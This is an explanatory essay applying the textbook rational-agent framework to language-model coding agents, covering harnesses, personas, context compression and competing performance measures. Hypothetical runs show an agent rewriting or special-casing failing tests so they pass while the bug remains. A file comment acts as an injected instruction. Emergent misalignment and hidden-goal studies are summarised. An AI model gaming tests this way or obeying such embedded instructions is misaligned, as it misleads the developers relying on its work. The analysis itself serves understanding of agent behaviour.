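# Applying the rational-agent framework to language-model agents

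## Rational agents and language-model agents

In artificial intelligence, a rational agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses the action it can expect to score best on a given standard of success. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig built the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, around this idea. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces it to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, the theologian Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, arguing that one should maximize the expected value of the outcome, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Some early AI researchers wanted to imitate human thinking instead, but the field adopted the rational view, which judges a machine's intelligence by how well its choices can be expected to serve the objectives it has.

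Language-model agents are much newer. A language-model agent consists of a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and ordinary code that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools such as a file editor. Engineers readily describe these systems in the textbook's vocabulary of goals, observations and actions. It is less clear whether that vocabulary fits, because nobody designed text prediction to fit the textbook's definition.

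### The textbook definition

Russell and Norvig's chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot's sensors might be cameras and its actuators motors. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by writing files, displaying information or sending packets. A percept is what the agent takes in at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything it has taken in so far. The agent function maps every possible percept sequence to an action or, for agents that randomize, to probabilities over actions. This function is a mathematical description of the agent's behaviour from the outside, while the agent program is the code that produces that behaviour on a physical machine.

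Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. The cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. One simple agent function has it suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Written as a table, it begins like this:

| Percept sequence | Action |
|---|---|
| A clean | Move right |
| A dirty | Suck |
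| B clean | Move left |
| B dirty | Suck |
| A clean, then A clean | Move right |
| A clean, then A dirty | Suck |

The table goes on forever unless someone caps the length of the sequences. It also gives no hint of whether this is a good way to behave. For that one needs a performance measure, a standard that scores the sequence of environment states the agent's actions bring about. A rational agent is then one that, for every percept sequence it could receive, selects the action with the highest expected score on the measure, given the evidence in the sequence and the agent's built-in knowledge. So what counts as rational at a given moment depends on four things: the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge of the environment, the actions open to it, and its percepts to date. In symbols, a rational choice after percept sequence $h$ is

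$$a^*(h) \in \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, M(s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots) \mid h, K, a \,\right]$$

where $M$ is the measure, $K$ the prior knowledge, $A$ the set of available actions and $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the states of the environment. The expectation assumes that the agent goes on choosing well afterwards.

Russell and Norvig specify all four for the vacuum cleaner. The performance measure adds a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps. The cleaner's prior knowledge includes the layout and the facts that sucking works and that clean squares stay clean, but not where the dirt is or where the cleaner will start. It can move left, move right or suck. Its sensors correctly report its location and whether there is dirt there. Under these conditions the simple table is rational, since no other agent has a higher expected score.

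Suppose both squares start dirty and the cleaner gets a point for each clean square after every action. It sucks, moves and sucks again, then shuttles between the two clean squares for the remaining 997 steps. From the third step on it scores two points a step, for a total of 1,998. If it loses a point for every move, the same behaviour scores 1,000, while a cleaner that stays put after the third step scores 1,997. The first cleaner is then no longer rational, although it has not changed, because rationality is a relation between behaviour and the four things on the list. The better cleaner also needs a record that both squares are clean, which the simple one lacks and no single percept supplies. If clean squares can get dirty again, the cleaner should check them now and then, and if it does not know the layout, it has to explore.

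Three remarks in the same chapter matter a great deal when the agent is a language model. In one, Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. One could view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays 4 on receiving the percepts "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. Russell extends the concept to corporations, nations and thermostats. The useful question is therefore whether describing a system as an agent makes it easier to understand or predict than a plain account of its parts would, and there is not much point in asking whether it is *really* an agent.

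The measure scores states of the environment and ignores the agent's opinion of how it has done. If that opinion counted, an agent could reach perfect rationality by deluding itself. A vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it sucks up can score well by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Awarding points for a clean floor instead removes this incentive, so the textbook advises scoring what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent ought to behave. According to *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a set of reader's notes, the definition is the same in the book's later edition. The notes also record an addition, that the measure comes from the designer and the machine may or may not contain an explicit representation of it.

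Finally, rationality concerns expected success, not actual success. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic, starts to cross, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner. He was unlucky but not irrational. But this does not excuse ignorance that the agent could have avoided. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking does not perceive the approaching truck, but is still irrational, because gathering information is itself an action, and looking first would have raised the expected score.

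### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In an example that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from Leiden University, "beautiful" is a single token while the rarer "Leiden" splits into two, "Lei" and "den". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that it comes next. If the text so far is "In a leap year the last day of February is the", a model might give 93% to "29th", 3% to "28th" and spread the remainder over everything else. Multiplying such probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

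$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

That is why *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) can define a language model, technically, as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens.

A program generates text by sampling from the distribution. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in for the next draw. The randomness comes from the draw, and engineers can remove it. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does so by fixing the seed of the random-number generator, so a given prompt always produces the same output. Without a fixed seed, two runs from the same starting point can diverge after a single unlikely token. Both cases fit the textbook's framework, in which an agent function can return either an action or probabilities over actions.

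The probabilities come from training, in two broad stages. In pretraining, developers start with a network whose parameters (its adjustable numbers) are random, and run it over a huge collection of web pages, books and code, often trillions of tokens. At each position the network predicts the next token, and the training procedure nudges the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. In the notation of van Duijn and colleagues, training maximizes

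$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where the $u_i$ are the tokens of the text, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the network can use and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers. What comes out is a base model, good at continuing documents and not yet much use as an assistant.

Post-training changes that. Developers first train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses. Van Duijn and colleagues also place training in tool use at this stage. Preference tuning follows. In its best-known form, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and the predicted verdicts serve as rewards. The training procedure then shifts the parameters towards answers that receive higher rewards. For mathematics and programming, a more direct method uses a program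 to check the result and return a reward of, say, +1 or −1, without human judgement.

After all this training, the model still only assigns probabilities to the next token. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* therefore still describes such a model as predicting what is likely to come next. That describes the mechanism accurately but is a little misleading about what the probabilities mean. Once a model has had thousands of rounds of reward for code that passes its checks, a high probability for a token may mean that similar continuations earned reward, and no longer means that a typical web page would continue that way.

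The model keeps nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues call language models memory-less functions, which take in text and produce text without changing their parameters. Anything the model is to take into account must be in its context, the text and other data it receives as input for one step, and the context has a limited length. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier messages with each call.

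### The harness and its loop

The software around the model is the harness, which some authors call a scaffold. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, a series of engineering posts for the software company LangChain popularized the formula "agent = model + harness" early in 2026.

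In the textbook's terms, the harness supplies the sensors and actuators. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) similarly says that the harness, not the model, determines what the agent can perceive and how it acts. It also says that a raw model is not an agent, whereas *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as a degenerate case of an agent, one that may answer once and do nothing else. Given the calculator remark, this disagreement seems to be more about which description is useful than about any fact.

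A model's performance can depend on its harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another on SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks. Those scores amount to one solved task and six, too few to put much weight on the sixfold ratio, though the direction is plausible. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports starker cases. In one, the model GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a statement in algebraic geometry, even with an expert guiding it. The same model found one in 20 hours without help inside Pharos, a harness that organizes model calls roughly like a research group. These cases are good evidence that a harness can matter, but Liu picked them from systems he helped to build, so they are a poor guide to how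 often it does. Harnesses also change faster than models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change an agent's behaviour without any change to the model, by altering the available tools, the handling of context or the stopping rule.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model's output requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and calls the model again. Each prompt therefore normally contains the whole previous prompt, with new material at the end. The loop stops when the model produces a final message to the user without a tool request. If the conversation nears the context limit, Codex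 replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far.

Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, a project to train agents that operate phone apps, write this loop almost in the textbook's own form. Their agent is a function from a history $h$ of observations and actions to a probability distribution over actions, and with a language model inside, it has three parts:

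$$h \;\longrightarrow\; \psi(h) \;\longrightarrow\; y \;\longrightarrow\; \xi(y) = a$$

The agent has three parts, and only the second is a language model. First, the context function $\psi$ turns the history into text short enough for the model, cutting or summarizing where necessary. The model then generates a token sequence $y$, one token at a time. Finally, a parser $\xi$ extracts from $y$ the action $a$, which is the command that the system will execute. The sequence $y$ may contain pages of reasoning, but only this command affects the environment.

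### A coding agent with three tools

A small coding agent illustrates all of this. A developer's calendar program has a bug that makes it give the date one month after 31 January as 31 February. The project has 40 tests, each of which runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the correct answer. Of these, 37 pass and 3 fail. The developer tells the agent to fix the date-handling bug so that all 40 tests pass. The harness gives the model three tools, for reading files, editing files, and running the tests. The editing tool works on any file in the project, including the one that contains the tests.

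The harness puts its standing instructions, the descriptions of the three tools and the developer's request into the context and calls the model. The model generates a few sentences about where the fault might lie, followed by a request, in a fixed format, to run the tests. This output is only text, so the harness has to parse it, recognize the request and run the tests. The test report lists 37 passes and 3 failures, with the names of the failed tests. The harness appends the request and the report to the context and calls the model again.

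The new input changes the probabilities, and the text sampled on the second call contains a request to read the file containing the date function. The harness appends the file's contents. On the third call, the model generates an edit that makes the function use the last day of the month when the date would otherwise not exist. The harness writes the edit to disk, which is the only step that changes the developer's files. The fourth call leads to another run of the tests, and the report now shows 40 passes. On the fifth call, the model generates a short message telling the developer that the bug is gone. The harness stops because the message contains no tool request. With other random draws, the model might have generated the request to read the file first, or edited the file without reading it.

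The textbook's remarks apply quite directly to this run. Reading the file before editing it corresponds to looking before crossing the road. The textbook's kind of performance measure would be based on the state of the files, not on the agent's opinion of its own performance in the closing message. Three of the four things on which rationality depends are fairly easy to identify, at least roughly. The actions are calls to the three tools and the final message. The percepts are the request and the tool results. The prior knowledge is whatever training has left in the model's parameters, along with the standing instructions. The performance measure is harder to identify because it could be the passing tests, a program that handles dates correctly, or the reward from training, and an agent can do well on one of these and badly on another.

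A language-model agent is almost trivially a mapping, since anything with inputs and outputs has an agent function, even a calculator. The claim that it maximizes a measure is substantive and might be false. Nothing in next-token prediction refers to the state of a calendar program, but post-training with a checking program does push the model towards code that passes checks.

Whether the coding agent maximizes a measure matters for predicting its behavior. Russell calls the usual approach to AI the standard model: "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". He worries that people cannot write down their objectives completely, and that a capable machine with a fixed, incomplete objective will pursue it anyway, perhaps acting in advance to prevent interference. His argument applies only to a machine that really does maximize. If the coding agent does, and its measure is the number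 of passing tests, one can predict that it will rewrite the three failing tests whenever that is a surer route than repairing the function, even in situations nobody has tried. If it does not, that prediction is unsupported, and so is the reassuring inference that an agent with a harmless measure will behave harmlessly. One would then have to find out some other way what the agent will do.

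## Deciding what the agent is and what it perceives and does

A vacuum cleaner's casing separates the agent from its environment, but the coding agent has no such obvious boundary. It consists of a neural network on rented hardware, a program on the developer's computer and the text passed between them. We can define the agent as any of these, or all of them together, and everything else is then the environment. This choice determines what counts as a percept and what counts as an action, and often who gets the credit or the blame.

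### Four places to draw the line

There are four main candidates: the network, the character it plays (usually a helpful AI assistant), the model together with its harness, and the whole deployed system. A deployed system may include sub-agents, which are further model loops that a main agent starts to handle parts of a job. For the coding agent, the choice works out like this:

| The agent is | It perceives | It acts through | Its environment includes |
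|---|---|---|---|
| The network | The context | The next token | The harness, the files and the developer |
| The character | Messages and tool results, as the text presents them | Its words and deeds in the text | The files and the developer, with the network as something like the laws of nature |
| The model plus the harness | The request and all tool results | Tool calls and messages | The files, the tests and the developer |
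| The deployed system | Everything that any of its parts reads | Anything that leaves the system | The developer's company and the users of the calendar |

It makes more sense to ask whether a particular *call* to the network belongs to the agent than to treat the whole network as the agent, even though the network is what developers train and release. The answer depends on what the harness does with the call's output. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how a language model can serve as a policy and also as the environment. With one prompt the model chooses an action, with another it predicts the state the action would lead to, and with a third it scores that state. A planning version of the coding agent could use a single network to propose an edit, predict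 what the tests would report and grade the result. If the whole network were the agent, it would be on both sides of the boundary between agent and environment.

Defining the agent as the network alone also makes it easy to credit the model with a change made in the harness. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an ability missing from a bare model can appear once the model is placed in a harness. Their example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. Language models failed to coordinate until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and verification, and then the models played reasonably well. Anyone who recorded only the models' names would have concluded that the models had learned to cooperate. Claude Opus 4.5's jump from 2% to 12%, when only the harness differed, could be misread in the same way. Swapping one part at a time and checking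 which swap changes the behaviour guards against this mistake.

Treating the model and the harness together as the agent fits the textbook better. In *Intelligent Agents*, an agent is an architecture plus a program, where the architecture passes percepts to the program, runs it, and feeds its choices to the actuators. A harness does all of this for a model. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) makes a stronger case, based on where such an agent's goals are located. It discusses Smallville, a simulated town where every resident is a language-model agent with a file, the memory stream, that holds its observations, plans and goals as ordinary sentences. One resident started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party and went on to invite everyone in town. Nothing in the network distinguishes this resident from its neighbours, because the same model runs them all. If the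 network is the agent, Smallville has a single inhabitant with everybody's goals at once, and those goals don't help predict who will organize a party. One can accept this argument without accepting the paper's further claim that sentences in a file can amount to beliefs and desires.

Sometimes even this line is too narrow. Suppose the coding agent hands the repair to a sub-agent and tells it to make all 40 tests pass, but doesn't mention that the developer wants the date bug fixed. The sub-agent rewrites the three failing tests. It followed its instructions, and the main agent never touched a test, so the fault in the handover is visible only when the line goes around both. But someone who looks only at the whole system will see that a request to fix a bug went in and altered tests came out, without learning which part to repair.

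Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent stays the same over time. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, note that a service may process one message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and may switch between two models along the way. According to *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a Lehigh University lecture announcement, the philosopher David Chalmers holds that people are talking to a virtual entity bound to the conversation's thread of memory, which would survive a change of model. Beckmann and Butlin think the best-supported candidates for having a mind include the model as it runs in a single conversation, which would not survive. If the harness switches models after the third call, the coding agent is one agent on the first view and two on the second. The textbook's definition of an agent does not depend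 on what, if anything, has a mind, but a developer needs to know about the switch to understand why the agent's habits changed halfway through.

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, are suspicious of drawing a boundary around an agent at all. They think people divide systems into bounded units because that is how people see the world, and they call the agency of language-model systems a facade over operations on large arrays of numbers. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have found the one true boundary, but a weaker one to the textbook's agent, which is only a tool for analysis. For the coding agent, the model plus the harness is the best default because it is the smallest unit that can change a file. One would still look at the network to compare two models, and at the whole system to investigate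 a botched handover.

If the boundary of a language-model agent appears in its prompt, drawing it differently may change the behaviour one set out to describe, a complication that does not arise with vacuum cleaners. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to frame what an AI's "self" is, including its weights (the network's parameters), a single running instance, a character and the scaffolded system, and describes experiments on whether models can take up these framings. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), Douglas and colleagues, who ran those experiments, showed that the framing can influence what a model does.

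### Simulators and role-play

The idea that the agent is a character comes from thinking about what text prediction involves. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a model trained only on prediction to a law of physics. The law determines how things move, but it is not one of those things and does not share their aims. Similarly, a network can continue a story about a smuggler and a border guard by writing good plans for both, although their goals conflict. The essay calls the network a simulator and the characters simulacra, which can appear together in a scene and vanish when it ends.

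For most reinforcement learning agents, the trained policy and the agent are the same thing, so there was little reason to distinguish them. *Simulators* argues that in a text predictor the two are distinct. It also proposes the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, and with any degree of competence up to the model's own. A model that gets better at prediction does not necessarily simulate more competent characters, since predicting chess games well includes predicting the blunders.

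*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) reaches a similar position and illustrates it with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the person gives up and asks for the answer, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. A human player who had chosen an object could not do this. The paper suggests that the model likewise never commits to one character, and that at each point there is a distribution of characters compatible with the text so far, which narrows as the text grows.

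On this view, the network has no goals, and it is a mistake to look for a hidden agent behind the characters it plays. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between acting and playing at acting starts to look "a little moot" once the system can send emails. The coding agent is a clear case, because its edit to the file on disk is real even if the network is only playing a programmer.

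But their paper deals with base models, and nearly everyone now uses post-trained models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that post-training refines a particular character, which they call the Assistant. On this account, people who use an AI assistant are mostly dealing with that character. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and it also began to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when they trained it on the same code but had the user ask for insecure code. The difference makes sense if training changes the model's picture of who is writing, since someone who puts security holes in a program is probably malicious unless they are following instructions. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) adds that some post-trained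 models can recognize their own writing while base models cannot, and interprets this as recognition of the Assistant.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that post-training only loosely tethers a model to its character. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each role. In all three models, the main direction of variation ran from fanciful roles such as bard and ghost to businesslike ones such as reviewer and consultant, with the default Assistant close to the businesslike end. Pushing the activity away from that end made the models more willing to identify as someone else. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near it, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature made them drift away. These models had 27 to 70 billion parameters and were well behind today's best,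 so the tether may be stronger now. In either case, one would expect the character to hold in a coding agent that is fixing date functions.

Giving an agent a role in its prompt seems to leave most of its prior knowledge, in the textbook's sense, in place. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied characters whose beliefs differ from modern ones, such as an Aristotle who denies that the Earth orbits the Sun. Prompting a model to play such a character changed its statements but had little effect on its internal representation of what is true. The kind of training that makes a model broadly malicious changed that representation a good deal. A coding agent playing a programmer who overlooks a bug may therefore still represent the bug internally.

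Marks and colleagues leave open whether all the goal-seeking comes from the character. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. They also describe an intermediate case, in which a simple mechanism switches between characters. For example, a company might train a model to keep users talking, and the model might learn to switch to whichever character the current user finds engaging. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters did, and studying the characters would not reveal that goal.

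The opposite mistake is to attribute a character's goal to the network. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that training gave the model this goal. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, so a good predictor would supply them.

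### The mapping in symbols

With the line around the model and the harness, the agent function is easy to write down. The harness turns the history $h$ into a context $c = k(h)$, and the agent draws its action from a policy that depends on the context alone:

$$c = k(h), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(a \mid h) = p\big(a \mid k(h)\big)$$

The function $f$ is the agent function, and $k$ is the context function that appeared as $\psi$ in the phone-app project. Many different token sequences $y$ can contain the same command, so the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences from which the parser $\xi$ extracts it:

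$$p(a \mid c) = \sum_{y \,:\, \xi(y) = a} \; \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$. The coding agent could write one sentence or three paragraphs before its request to run the tests, and each version adds to the probability of the same action. If the agent is instead the network alone, it includes only $p_\theta$, and $k$ and $\xi$ are part of the environment.

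The model's internal state does not change the mapping. While a model processes a text, it keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens and uses them for later ones. With fixed parameters, these results are a function of the tokens, so storing them saves recomputation but adds no information. When the harness replaces a long text with a summary, the model has to compute new results from the summary. The links these results create between steps do matter for a separate dispute. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that little more than the transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin argue against him by calculating that Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 64,000 such links feeding into its prediction after 101 tokens.

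### Tokens or tool calls

The formula for $p(a \mid c)$ treats a whole command as one action, but one could also treat each token as an action. Suppose a longer session of the coding agent consists of 30 calls to the model, each producing 400 tokens and ending in a tool call or a final message. The agent has then taken 30 actions by the first count and 12,000 by the second.

The most likely first token may not begin the most likely call. Suppose the output begins with "Edit" 60% of the time and with "Run" 40% of the time. "Edit" leads to three different edits equally often, while "Run" always leads to running the tests. Each edit then has a probability of 20%, and running the tests has a probability of 40%. A program that always takes the most likely token will begin with "Edit", even though running the tests is the most likely call. Similarly, the token that scores best when judged by itself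 may not belong to the best call.

Small risks also look different. If one token in 10,000 is a bad draw that sends the work in a wrong direction, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one in a session is

$$1 - 0.9999^{12{,}000} \approx 0.70$$

If we count each call as a step, the same risk appears as a 4% chance of going wrong at each of 30 steps. The actual risk depends on how often the agent recovers from its mistakes, which it often can when it gets a test report after every edit.

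For most purposes, tool calls are the better unit of action, because a performance measure scores states of the environment and a single token does not change the files. Tokens are the better unit for explaining how sampling works or how training adjusts the model. The statements "it only predicts the next token" and "it decided to run the tests first" do not contradict each other, because the first describes the 12,000 token-level actions and the second describes the 30 tool calls.

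### What compression loses

Contexts are limited and histories are not, so sooner or later the harness has to cut or summarize. Different histories can then produce the same context, and whenever they do, the agent must treat them alike:

$$k(h_1) = k(h_2) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p\big(a \mid k(h_1)\big) = p\big(a \mid k(h_2)\big) \ \text{ for every action } a$$

Suppose a developer starts one long session by saying that the test file is correct and off limits, and another by saying that the three failing tests are out of date and need changing. Hours later, the harness reduces both sessions to the same summary, which mentions a date bug and three failing tests but omits the developer's instructions. The agent should edit the date function in the first session and the tests in the second. But because it now sees only the summary, it gives each action the same probability in both sessions,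 and the two probabilities add up to at most 1. In at least one session, it will therefore take the right action no more than half the time. A better summary can fix this, but a better model cannot, because the instructions never reach it.

How to judge the mistake depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. If the agent is the network alone, the developer's instruction is not among the percepts in its context, and the network may have made the best choice available. If the agent includes the harness, it received the instruction and lost it. The instruction is still part of this larger agent's percept sequence. *Intelligent Agents* points out that a program has to remember its percepts if its actions are to depend on them, so the larger agent falls short by that standard.

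Forgetting does no harm as long as all the histories that lead to the same context have the same best action. The vacuum cleaner's program looks only at the current percept, which cuts the number of cases from $4^T$ for a sequence of $T$ percepts to 4, and in its simple world it performs no worse as a result. The coding agent can reduce the risk of losing the developer's instruction by writing it in a notes file and rereading it later. Van Duijn and colleagues compare such storage to a notebook that its owner reliably consults, which some philosophers count as part of the owner's memory.

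### Random draws and reasoning

The textbook allows an agent to choose randomly, but sampling makes the agent function harder to observe. *Intelligent Agents* notes that one would have to try each percept sequence many times to find the probability of each action. For a 95% chance of seeing an action the agent takes 1% of the time, one needs about 300 runs from the same context. One run in which the coding agent leaves the tests alone is therefore weak evidence of how often it does so.

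An agent that samples the best action 90% of the time and a worse one otherwise would have a higher expected score if it always picked the best. The textbook therefore says that randomizing is usually not rational for an agent on its own, though it can help one that lacks information. For example, a vacuum cleaner that can detect dirt but not its own location may have a rule to move left whenever the floor is clean. If it starts on the left square, it will push against the wall forever. If it flips a coin to choose a direction, it reaches the other square in two steps on average. Similarly, a little randomness may keep a coding agent from repeating a failed repair when its summary omits the repairs it has already tried, though a record of past attempts would be better.

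Reasoning text fits the definition less neatly. The model may generate several pages of it before a tool call without changing a file. If tokens are the actions, reasoning is a long series of actions that affect only the model's later input. Like looking before crossing the road, it improves the next choice, but it brings in no new information from outside. If tool calls are the actions, reasoning is part of the computation that produces them and doesn't involve the environment. Marks and colleagues find it similarly unclear whether a model treats its reasoning as something the Assistant character does or as a calculation that helps determine what the Assistant does.

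Either way, reasoning can change the agent's behaviour considerably. Shanahan and colleagues observe that in a game of twenty questions, the chatbot could write down an object in a monologue hidden from the player. As long as the harness keeps this note in the context, later answers can depend on it, and regenerating the last reply should produce the same object. The network is unchanged, but it now behaves as if it had chosen an object and stuck to it. If the harness deletes the note between turns, later answers can no longer depend on it.

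### The prompt's three roles

The vacuum cleaner's program is in its circuits, its percepts come from its sensors, and the standard of success is in the designer's specification. For the coding agent, one piece of text can serve as program, percept and standard of success. The developer's request to fix the date-handling bug so that all 40 tests pass is a percept because it reaches the agent from outside. It also acts as a program because it changes how the network responds to everything after it. With a different prompt, the same network would review the code or write a poem about it. The request also states a goal, which may or may not be the agent's performance measure.

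*Simulators* treats the prompt as a major part of the agent's specification, and one that the network does not control. The essay presents this as somewhat reassuring, because a model never influences its own prompts during pretraining, so training gives it no direct incentive to steer them. That argument is weaker for a model trained in a tool loop, where its output becomes part of its later input and the reward depends on how the whole sequence turns out.

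Because of this overlap, a percept can also act as an instruction. Suppose the file with the date function contains an old comment telling programmers to update the tests whenever they don't match the function. When the agent reads the file, the comment enters the context as a percept. But it is also an instruction in the same language as the developer's request, so the agent may follow it. A vacuum cleaner's program, by contrast, can't be changed by the dirt it perceives. Model developers mark standing instructions, requests and tool results differently, and train models to give them different weight. But these marks are also tokens in the context, and how closely the model follows them is a property of $p(a \mid c)$ that has to be tested.

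### The size of the table

In principle one could write out the entire mapping, as with the first rows of the vacuum cleaner's table. Take a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 200,000 positions. If tokens are the actions, the table needs a row for every possible context, and the number of full-length ones is

$$100{,}000^{200{,}000} = \left(10^5\right)^{200{,}000} = 10^{1{,}000{,}000}$$

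Including all the shorter contexts increases this by about a thousandth of a percent. Each row would hold 100,000 probabilities, one for each token that might come next. For comparison, *Intelligent Agents* gives the table for chess at least $10^{150}$ rows, and the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. A laboratory that tested the model on a billion different contexts would have checked one row in $10^{999{,}991}$. Most of the rest are gibberish that no harness will assemble, but there are also far too many sensible ones to test.

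The textbook describes the challenge of AI as producing the behaviour of a vast table from a smallish program, and a network of some billions of parameters is a remarkable example. But even a calculator has such a table, and Gardner and Baulin complain that some broad definitions of an agent might include soap bubbles. One version of the coding agent repairs the date function, and another rewrites the three failing tests. Both have complete tables with the same contexts and the same available actions, and the definition of an agent function doesn't favour either. Calling one better, or predicting which one a developer will get, requires a standard for scoring what they do.

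## Identifying the performance measure

In the textbook's vacuum-cleaner example, the designer writes down a single performance measure. A language-model agent has at least six candidate measures, set by different people at different times. The conflicts between these measures are easiest to see in a case where the tests contain mistakes.

Suppose two of the calendar program's three failing tests are wrong. Both check the date one month after a day in late January 2028. The right answer is 29 February, because 2028 is a leap year, but the tests require 28 February. In run A, the coding agent repairs the date function, passes 38 tests and reports that the other two contradict the calendar. In run B, it adds lines that recognize the exact dates in the three failing tests and return the answers those tests require. All 40 tests pass, but the bug remains for every other date that triggered it.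 In run C, the agent notices the conflict, changes no files and asks the developer which answer is right, so 37 tests still pass.

| Candidate measure | Who sets it | When it applies | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | The model's developer | Pretraining | Text |
| Learned preference reward | Human raters, through a model of their verdicts | Post-training | Text, as the raters see it |
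| Checkable task reward | Whoever writes the checking program | Post-training | An answer or the final state of the files |
| Goal in the prompt | The user | Use | States of the world, described in words |
| Written specification | The model's developer | Training and use | Mostly conduct |
| Outside grader | A reviewer or benchmark author | After the run | The final files or the record of the run |

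### Prediction loss

Pretraining minimizes the prediction loss, which is the negative of the sum of log probabilities from the first section:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model gives "29th" a probability of 93% and the text continues with "29th", that token adds 0.07 to the loss. If the text instead continues with "28th", which the model gave 3%, that token adds 3.5.

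Achieving a low loss is different from choosing actions for their consequences, because in pretraining the model's output has no consequences. The text already exists, so whatever the model predicts for one position, the next position contains the word the author wrote. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes pretraining as behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded behaviour.

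A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose that, in the training text, 70% of programmers in the coding agent's position repaired the function and 30% special-cased the tests. If the model gives the repair a probability $p$, its expected loss is

$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log (1-p)$$

This is smallest at $p = 0.7$. A perfect predictor will therefore special-case the tests in 30% of the runs sampled from it, even if it accurately represents that the bug will remain. An agent that chose its actions to make the calendar correct would repair the function every time. Predicting text well often requires modeling the consequences of actions accurately, but the loss does not favor actions with good consequences.

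The loss also does not rank the three runs, because it compares models on a fixed text, and here one model has produced three texts. Ranking the runs by total log probability would mostly reward brevity. At an average loss of 0.5 per token, a run of 300 tokens has a total loss of 150 and a run of 2,000 tokens has a total loss of 1,000, so run C would probably rank first because it is short.

### Rewards in post-training

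In the usual formula for a preference reward, the model of the raters' verdicts, $r$, gives each response to a prompt $x$ a number. The difference between two numbers determines how likely a rater is to prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_1) - r(x,\,y_2))}}$$

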